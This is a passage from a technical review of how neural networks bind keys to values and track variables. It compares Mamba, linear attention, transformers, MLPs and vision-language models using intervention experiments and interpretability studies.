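Ordinary attention can look back at every earlier position, so the memory it needs grows with the text. A state space model instead keeps a block of numbers of fixed size, called the state, and updates it at each token. Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, write the update and the output of one such model, Mamba-2, as

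H_t = a_t H_{t−1} + x_t b_tᵀ

y_t = H_t c_t

Here x_t is the input at position t, a_t sets how much of the old state the layer keeps, b_t sets where the new input goes, and c_t sets what the layer reads out. In Mamba and Mamba-2, a_t, b_t and c_t depend on the input, so the layer can store some tokens and ignore others, but it can't go back to a token it didn't store.

Mamba applies a short convolution before each state space step. At each position, the convolution normally takes a weighted sum of the current position and the three before it. Training sets the weights, which are then the same for every text. A short convolution can therefore carry a key one or two positions forward, but it can't search the text for a matching key.

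Linear attention removes the step in ordinary attention that rescales the scores so that they add up to 1. If k_i and v_i are the two vectors that the layer computes at position i, the output for a query vector q is

Σ v_i (k_i · q) = (Σ v_i k_iᵀ) q

The sum in brackets doesn't depend on the query, so the layer can carry it forward as a single matrix and add one term per token. Each term is a tensor product, so the matrix has the same form as Smolensky's sum of bound pairs. The Mamba-2 state also has this form if its decay factor a_t is removed.

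### Corrupting a key and restoring it

Arora and colleagues tested ordinary attention and six other architectures. Based alternates short convolutions with linear attention, and DeltaNet is a kind of linear attention that can replace what it stored under a key. Mamba and the older H3 are state space models, and Hyena and BaseConv are built on convolutions. Each network had two layers and read 32 pairs, then one query, from a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. The researchers trained every architecture at five widths, from 16 to 256 numbers per position, and chose the best learning rate for each.

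They then corrupted the queried key in the list and restored the second layer's input at one position at a time. The table shows the probability of the correct answer at each architecture's best width.

| Architecture | Intact | Key corrupted | Restored at the value | Restored at the query |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | 100% | 4.8% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.9% | 6.4% | 98.9% | 8.2% |
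| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 85.3% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 85.3% |
| Hyena | 29.9% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 29.9% |
| BaseConv | 8.5% | 7.8% | 8.3% | 8.2% |
| H3 | 1.8% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 0.6% |

Attention and Based used induction, since the key's identity had reached the value before the second layer. Mamba, DeltaNet and Hyena used direct retrieval, since the first layer had already brought the answer to the query. BaseConv and H3 barely learned the task, so the test can't show much about them.

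If a single layer performs the whole task in Mamba, a one-layer network should be enough, and it was. At a width of 256, one-layer Mamba was 96 percent accurate, compared with 91 percent for the two-layer version. One-layer attention failed, as expected, because attention needs two layers to perform induction.

### What happens inside Mamba's single layer

Direct retrieval means only that a single layer finds the answer. Arora and colleagues found that, within that layer, Mamba depends on its short convolution. Mamba learned the task when the convolution covered at least two positions, but not when it covered only the current token or was removed.

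Arora and colleagues then repeated the corrupt-and-restore test on the convolution's output. In nine of the ten trained Mamba networks that recalled well enough to test, the first layer's convolution carried the key's identity past the value to the next key. In the sequence A 2 C 3 F 9, for example, the position of F would hold the identities of both C and 3. The state space step then only has to retrieve the pair when C appears again. They conclude that Mamba does perform induction, because it associates the key with the value first and retrieves the value later. Their definition of induction is looser than the usual one, in which the key's identity is held at the value's position.

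Where a model combines a key with its value may depend on how far its convolution reaches. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, trained a simplified one-layer Mamba whose convolution covers only two positions. Its weights compare the query with the token just before each stored value, so the model combines the pair at the value, as in ordinary induction. It could not combine them at the next key, because the convolution there does not reach back to the earlier key.

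The first test grouped Mamba separately from attention only because it was applied between layers and not within them. Arora and colleagues did not look inside the layers of DeltaNet or Hyena in the same way, so these models may also associate and retrieve in two steps.

How much the convolution matters also depends on training. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, found that Mamba and Hyena learn recall only within a narrow range of learning rates, so a badly chosen rate can make an architecture look incapable of it. They also found that a one-layer transformer can solve the recall task once it has a convolution.

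Boesch and Wee measured both effects in one-layer networks with 32 pairs and a state of 1,024 numbers. Adding a convolution raised recall from 0.52 to 0.98 in a version of DeltaNet and from 0.15 to 0.59 in Mamba-2. With a better learning rate, however, the DeltaNet version reached 0.87 without a convolution, while Mamba-2 never averaged more than 0.17 without one. DeltaNet must therefore have another way to link a key to its value.

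### Pairs that are not next to each other

A convolution works well for associative recall because the value always follows the key directly. In sentences like "John had chicken and Mary had pork", other words separate each name from its food, and the number of words between them can vary. Arora and colleagues therefore created a second task, Associative Treecall. A random grammar generates each text as a tree, and the network has to output a given symbol's parent, which may be several tokens away.

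Mamba matched or beat every other architecture at every width. Attention, Based and, this time, BaseConv relied mainly on induction, while the others relied on direct retrieval. Some of the models' accuracy came from memorising, because the grammar makes some pairs more common than others. When Arora and colleagues kept a fifth of the possible question-answer combinations out of training, attention at a width of 256 got 96 percent of the familiar combinations right but only 68 percent of the new ones.

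On this task, Mamba no longer needed its convolution and still reached 93.4 percent without it at a width of 256. Restoring the second layer's input at the value recovered most of the lost performance. Mamba had learned a two-layer induction mechanism like attention's, in which the first layer's state space step moves the key's identity to the value. The components of the same architecture can therefore play different roles depending on the task and on which other components are present.

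At a coarse level, Attention, Based and Mamba use the same algorithm. They associate the key with its value and later find the value by matching the key. Attention makes the association with an attention head, while Based and Mamba use a convolution. Mamba also puts the pair in a different place and needs a different number of layers, so a finding such as "the second layer reads the key at the value" would not transfer to it.

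### Mamba and Pythia as language models

The networks above were trained only on synthetic sequences. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compares two small language models, Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M, both trained on the Pile with the same tokenizer.

Wang and colleagues first compared Pythia and Mamba using sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal states into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most closely over a million tokens. The average correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.76 when they searched a second Pythia model with a different random seed, so changing the architecture seemed to matter little more than changing the seed.

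The comparison slightly favours Mamba, which has twice as many layers and so twice as many candidates for the best match. The closest matches were also mostly simple features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark, and two models could share all of these and still bind differently.

Wang and colleagues' second comparison is closer to binding. They gave Mamba sequences in which B immediately follows A and A later returns, then replaced parts of its internal state to find which ones the prediction of B depends on. The state in layer 17 of 24 mattered most. That layer's convolution joins A and B at the token after B, and the layer stores the pair from that position. Arora and colleagues found the same displacement in their small networks, where the token after the value is the next key. Wang and colleagues call the displacement "off by one" and don't know why it forms.

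One paper concludes that Mamba and transformers implement the same induction algorithm, but it didn't measure how similar their circuits are. Its test covers only adjacent tokens, so it doesn't show whether Mamba has the order labels or pointers that transformers use in longer lists.

### How many pairs a fixed state can hold

A model with a fixed state has a limit that ordinary attention avoids, because each new pair has to share the same numbers with all the earlier ones. Koren and colleagues derived this limit for their simplified Mamba. It compresses each key to N numbers and each value to D numbers, and its state is the sum of their products. Compressed keys overlap slightly, so a query retrieves the right value plus a little of every other one. The probability of a correct answer is approximately

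p ≈ Φ( √(ND / (F + N)) − √(2 log V) )

where F is the number of pairs, V is the vocabulary size and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. More pairs add more noise, and a larger vocabulary adds more wrong answers that the noise might favour.

With N = 16 and a vocabulary of 1,024, for example, the formula gives 50 percent recall of 64 pairs when D is about 69. Doubling the number of pairs to 128 raises the required D to about 125, while doubling the vocabulary instead raises it only to 76. The formula closely matched the accuracies of trained networks, including the full Mamba after one constant was adjusted. Koren and colleagues used the best of several seeds for each size, so the formula describes how much a network can store, not how reliably training reaches that capacity.

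They also prove that any model with a fixed state needs memory proportional to at least F log V. A better binding mechanism could use the state more efficiently but couldn't remove this limit.

Fixed-state networks can fail because of their training, even when they have enough capacity. Boesch and Wee gave two-layer networks only four pairs, followed by a stretch of distracting tokens and then a query. Three kinds of fixed-state network performed at chance, even with the shortest stretch, while networks with attention always answered correctly. But when Boesch and Wee varied the distance between the pairs and the query during training, a network of one of these kinds learned the task with seven of ten seeds. That architecture could therefore hold the pairs, but under the original training it hadn't learned to retain them through the distracting tokens.

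### Altered transformers and a network without attention

Three features of the transformer might help it handle abstract roles. Li and Webb removed them one at a time and trained each version on their ABA/ABB rule task with a vocabulary of 10,000.

| Network | Flip rate |
| --- | --- |
| Standard transformer | 100% |
| Separate MLP weights for each position | 100% |
| One shared projection for queries, keys and values | 100% |
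| Attention scores from a small neural network | about 90% |
| MLP with no attention | 100% |

The last network has no way to move information selectively between words. It receives all the words at once, joined into one vector of 1,024 numbers, and passes it through four blocks. All five runs had a flip rate of 100 percent, but they took about 40,000 training steps to reach their highest accuracy, twice as many as the transformer. Tying words to fixed roles lowered the network's flip rate, as it did in the transformer. A version with eight blocks also had a flip rate of 100 percent on the pair-binding task.

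Li and Webb conclude that symbolic mechanisms arise mainly from diverse data, not from the architecture. This fits their tasks, which have only a few words in fixed places. But when Arora and colleagues trained different architectures on the same data, with 32 pairs, the models scored from 1.8 to 100 percent. An MLP of this kind also has separate weights for each place in the input, so what it learns about the first two pairs would not carry over to a third.

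### Why equal flip rates can hide different mechanisms

In the transformer, Li and Webb change only the state at the third word, so a flip shows that this state carries information about the rule. The MLP has no separate state for each word, so they add the average difference between ABA and ABB prompts to its whole hidden vector in every block. A flip there shows that this information is somewhere in the network, but not which word it belongs to or at what stage it matters.

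The result still shows that the added vector doesn't simply contain the new answer, because word identity cancels out of the averages. The MLP must have a signal for the rule that doesn't depend on the words. In the transformer, that signal is the role of the third word, but the MLP's signal might only indicate which of the last two words to output.

The pair-binding task has a similar weakness, because its averages differ only in which pair the question is about. A flip rate of 100 percent therefore doesn't show that the MLP attached a label to each entity and attribute, which Feng and Steinhardt's hypothesis requires. Li and Webb say that how an MLP implements these mechanisms is an open question. Changing one block or one part of the vector at a time would help answer it. They located the transformer's signal in a similar way, by replacing the output of one head at a time.

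### Binding between images and text

Most vision-language models contain a transformer language model that receives part of its input from an image encoder. Saravanan and colleagues found binding vectors in one such model.

They also tested factorizability by replacing the states at the image region of one object with those of an object from another image. The model assigned the first object's item to the new object, even though the new object did not have the colour mentioned in the text. Exchanging the labels at the colour words had no effect on the answers. The model needs the colour while it reads, because the text identifies each object only by its colour. Afterwards, it seems to match the object and the item directly.

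Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Grounding IDs*, found labels with more specific content. Their images have four rows, each with one object and a symbol such as & or @, and the model is asked what a given row contains. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, they swapped the states of objects from different rows between two images. Accuracy on the altered image fell from 100 to 2 percent, because 98 percent of the answers followed the symbol that had been next to the object in its original image.

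A further test suggests that the object's state contains the symbol itself rather than an abstract row label, which could also have explained the previous result. Hasani and colleagues moved objects into an image that used four other symbols, then asked about a symbol from the original image, such as &. The model named the object that had come from the & row 86 percent of the time. They compare this to the lexical mechanism in text, where a model finds an item through the queried word. The symbols may make this mechanism more likely, since they give each row a name that the question repeats.

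*Visual symbolic mechanisms* finds that these models index objects by location, and traces some of their binding errors to failures in this indexing. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that information about the order of objects comes mainly from the image encoder and less from the language model. Strengthening this information corrected binding errors in natural images. Finding a binding vector in the language model therefore doesn't show that the language model built it as it would for text, because the vector may contain a label that the image encoder produced.

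Training on images can also change how a model binds text. In *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), a model trained only on text relied almost entirely on token positions to link items. After further training that included image versions of the same task, it relied more on token content, and its accuracy on texts unlike those in its training rose from 37.2 to 69.5 percent. Position was not a useful cue in the image versions, which may be why the model learned to match content.

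## How closely small trained models match large language models

Training a small network on a single task can show which binding mechanisms are possible and what leads to them. To show that a large language model uses the same mechanism, researchers need to run the same tests on both. They have come closest to this with the ABA/ABB rule task. Li and Webb based their version on an earlier one that had been used to find a three-part mechanism in large models.

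### Three kinds of attention head

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) describe the mechanism in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Their main prompts contain two complete examples of ABA or ABB and an incomplete third, all built from random tokens. Llama-3.1 70B completes 95 percent of them correctly. According to Yang and colleagues, it uses three kinds of attention head:

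1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, compare the third item of each example with the first two. They pass on the matching item's place in the example, which amounts to the variable A or B.
2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, work at the last position of the prompt. They use the variables from the complete examples to predict which variable comes next.
3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, find the token that has this variable in the incomplete example and copy it to the output.

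The last step works only if the model has already bound A and B to the tokens of the incomplete example. Yang and colleagues assume it does this with something like Feng and Steinhardt's binding vectors, but they didn't test this.

To find the heads, they used interchange interventions on pairs of prompts. For example, one prompt might follow ABA and end in "sun tree", while the other follows ABB and ends in "tree sun", so the answer to both is "sun". Copying a head's output from the second prompt into the first should change nothing if the head carries the answer, but should produce "tree" if it carries the variable. Mainly early heads had this effect at the third item of each example, and mainly middle heads had it at the last position. To find retrieval heads, they used two prompts with the same rule but the last two tokens swapped, so only the answer differed.

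Other tests supported this account. The heads attended to the expected positions. The outputs of the abstraction and symbolic induction heads depended more on the variable than on the token, while those of the retrieval heads depended more on the token. A linear decoder could identify the variable from the first two kinds of head with over 98 percent accuracy, even for tokens absent from its training data. Disabling the highest-scoring heads of any kind quickly brought the probability of the right answer close to zero. Disabling low-scoring heads in the same layers did so only when almost all of them were disabled.

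Symbolic induction heads are mostly not the standard induction heads that researchers have tracked through pretraining. Across all heads in Llama-3.1 70B, scores for the two kinds correlated at only 0.11. The point in training when standard induction heads form is therefore a poor guide to when this mechanism forms.

### Which models have them

Yang and colleagues tested 13 models from four families, this time with ten examples in each prompt. The nine Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models did the task almost perfectly, and all had the three kinds of head in the same order. The four GPT-2 models, which have up to 1.5 billion parameters, did poorly. They had very few abstraction heads for ABA and none for ABB, although some of their heads passed the tests for the other two kinds. Yang and colleagues suggest that symbolic mechanisms may appear only above a certain model size or amount of training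 data.

Llama-3.1 70B also went through the three stages on analogies between letter strings and between words, but often with different heads. For example, the scores for symbolic induction heads on antonym problems had a correlation of −0.63 with their scores on synonym problems. Even a single model can therefore carry out the same procedure with different components.

### A rotation in place of two kinds of head

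Li and Webb's small networks also developed symbol abstraction heads, which passed the same kinds of intervention, attention and similarity tests as those in large models. This is the best-tested match between small and large models in this area. The networks have the same design and size as GPT-2 Small, which suggests that size alone doesn't explain why GPT-2 lacks these heads. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) reports an "abstraction head" in a two-layer model, but the shared name doesn't show that it works the same way.

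The small networks differ in how they apply the rule. In "cat dog cat sun tree", the state at the last position stores "sun" and "tree" in separate subspaces, one for the A word and one for the B word. Li and Webb propose that the network then rotates these subspaces, or leaves them alone, depending on the rule. In a simplified version with one number for each word, the state is (a, b) and the output layer reads the second number. Under ABB, the network leaves the state unchanged and the output is b. Under ABA, it makes a quarter turn,

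(a, b) → (−b, a)

and the output is a. The network needs no separate search for the right word, because both words are already at the last position.

In a principal component analysis of the states in all layers together, the state follows an arc through the layers, from a region that reflects the word's role to one that reflects the right answer. This is one piece of evidence, but the method often produces arcs from any data that change gradually.

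The other evidence comes from linear probes. Li and Webb ended every prompt with the same two words, in either order. Under the ABA rule, "sun" is the answer when it is the A word, and under ABB it is the answer when it is the B word. They trained a probe on prompts with one rule to predict whether a given word was the answer, then tested it on prompts with the other. In layers 0 to 4, the probe's predictions always matched the word's role as A or B, and from layer 7 onwards they always matched whether the word was the answer.

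These results show that information about the answer replaces information about roles in the middle layers. They don't show that a rotation causes the change, since copying the chosen word into a new subspace could produce the same probe results. Li and Webb report no intervention on the rotation.

They suggest, but haven't tested, that the other two kinds of head may need more varied rules and more uncertainty about which rule applies. This is plausible because a network with two possible rules and one example needs only a switch with two settings, whereas Llama has to identify the kind of pattern and combine evidence from several examples.

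On the pair-binding task, the small network seems to have a separate retrieval step. Li and Webb distinguished two stages by swapping either the order of the pairs, which leaves the answer unchanged, or the attributes, which changes it. The heads that carry the attribute come after the two that carry the pair's label and are spread over several layers, with the strongest in layers 3 to 5. This resembles the lookbacks in Llama-3-70B, which retrieves an order label and then the item. So far the resemblance is only an analogy, because Li and Webb didn't run their test on a large model.

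### Variable programs and a circuit in LLaMA-13B

LLaMA-13B may contain a counterpart to the network that Wu and colleagues trained on variable assignments. In *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* (2023), Davies, Nadeau and colleagues gave LLaMA arithmetic problems in which x and y have two-digit values. They looked for the components that bring the value of x to the last position, where the model can use it in the calculation.

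Their method gives each of the model's 1,640 attention heads and MLPs a weight w between 0 and 1. It replaces the component's output v with

w · v + (1 − w) · v′

where v′ is the same component's output on another prompt. Training adjusts the weights to replace as few components as possible while meeting two conditions. If the other prompt has a different x, the model should give that prompt's answer. If it has a different operation, such as subtraction instead of addition, the answer should stay the same, because the value of x has not changed.

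The table shows how often the model's first digit met each condition on new problems.

| Components replaced | New x | New operation | New x, multiplication | New operation, with multiplication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18% | 91% | 11% | 93% |
| Ten, found with the first condition only | 93% | 11% | 82% | 13% |
| Ten, found with both conditions | 84% | 82% | 84% | 91% |

With only the first condition, the method selected ten MLPs, mostly in late layers, which probably write the finished answer. With both conditions, it selected nine attention heads in layers 11 to 19 and one MLP in layer 27 of the 40-layer model. These components also worked for multiplication, which Davies and colleagues had left out of the search.

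The experiment changed only the last position, so it shows which components deliver the value but not how LLaMA linked the value to x. The heads might find the value through a binding vector or by matching the letter x.

In Wu and colleagues' network, a few heads also bring the value to the last position. Wu and colleagues cite the LLaMA circuit as related work but don't test whether the two correspond. The small network follows a chain of assignments and outputs the value as its answer, so the value reaches the last position near the end of the network. LLaMA looks up a directly stated value and then has to calculate with it, which may be why most of its circuit is in the first half of the model. A proper comparison would trace a changed digit through both models on the same one-hop programs and check whether LLaMA also keeps names and digits in separate subspaces.

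Similar attention patterns would not be enough to show that small trained models and large language models bind entities in the same way. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) tested Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE models with about a billion parameters on a task that binds names to cities. In Pythia, heads selected for attending to the right city hurt performance, and they attended mainly to the first token of the text. In OLMo, the heads that performed the binding also attended mainly to the first token.

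### Tracking a state that keeps changing

Small models can also learn different algorithms for the same task, as Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) found in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects. After each permutation, the model has to output the objects' current order.

Tracking permutations differs from static binding, where each pair stays as first stated and the model only has to find it. After many permutations, no single place in the text contains the answer, because it depends on every rearrangement in order. Two layers are enough for induction on a list of any length, but the known transformer methods for tracking permutations of five objects need a number of layers that grows roughly with the logarithm of the sequence length.

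Some models learned what Li and colleagues call the associative algorithm. Each layer combines the results for two neighbouring stretches of the sequence:

h(t, l) = h(t − 2^(l−1), l − 1) · h(t, l − 1)

Here h(t, l) is the combined effect of the last 2^l permutations up to position t. The first layer combines two permutations, the second four and the third eight, so seven layers are enough for 100. The same doubling could in principle let Wu and colleagues' network follow a 13-hop chain in four layers, though on shorter chains the value seems to move one hop at a time.

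Other models first computed parity, which is whether the rearrangements so far amount to an even or odd number of swaps. Parity depends only on the number of odd permutations, regardless of their order. It rules out half of the possible answers, and the models then used an associative procedure to choose among the rest. Interventions and probes supported both accounts, although Li and colleagues caution that a different mechanism could produce the same results. Models with the purely associative algorithm generally learned faster and performed better on longer sequences.

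Model size had little effect on which algorithm formed. GPT-2 models divided about evenly between the associative algorithm and its parity version, whether or not they had already trained on text. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had trained on text and the parity version if they started from random weights. Changing only the order of the training data sometimes changed which algorithm a model learned.

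Li and colleagues could also influence which algorithm a model learned by first training it on a different task. Models first trained to predict parity went on to use the parity version, even Pythia models already trained on text. Models with random initial weights always learned the associative algorithm if they were first trained on artificial documents with statistical topics. Training first on random sequences made no difference.

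Li and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether models use either algorithm for situations described in ordinary language. Their training rewards the model for knowing the complete state after every step, which ordinary text rarely does. Oh and Demberg found that language models in the box-swapping task keep the original labels and apply the swap when they answer. But that task has only one swap, so it can't show what the models would do with a hundred swaps.

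### Small models as evidence

Small models let researchers control the training data completely. Wu and colleagues could remove shortcuts one at a time, and Li and Webb could change the vocabulary without changing the network. Such comparisons are rarely possible with large models from different families because they differ in so many ways. Researchers can also save every checkpoint of a small model and repeat its training with many seeds. A single small network can be a counterexample to a general claim, such as the claim that a transformer of GPT-2 Small's size can't form symbol abstraction heads.

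The main objection is that training on one task removes the competing demands that shape a large model. A small network can use all its heads and its whole residual stream for binding. Its prompts also all have the same form, which probably makes a solution like the rotation easier to use. A large model has to use the same components for many other tasks and can't predict which questions will appear in the text.

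The permutation experiments directly support this objection. Pythia models with the same design and the same final task tended to learn different algorithms depending on whether they had trained on text first, though earlier training on text made little difference to GPT-2.

On the rule task, a prediction about Llama based only on Li and Webb's small networks could also have failed. It would have correctly included symbol abstraction heads, but also a rotation where Yang and colleagues found symbolic induction and retrieval heads. Llama might use a rotation as well, but Yang and colleagues didn't look for one.

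Large models also differ from one another, so a small model may match one family and not another. Oh and Demberg found that Gemma 2 9B seems to match labels in a way that Llama 3.2 3B does not. Llama's weaker performance doesn't seem to explain the difference, because they got much the same result when they kept only the questions Llama had answered correctly.

Small models seem to provide better evidence about what can cause a mechanism to form than about which mechanism a particular large model uses. Researchers could test the objection about competing demands in small models by training Li and Webb's networks on the rule task together with ordinary text and a wider range of rules, then checking whether symbolic induction and retrieval heads replace the rotation.
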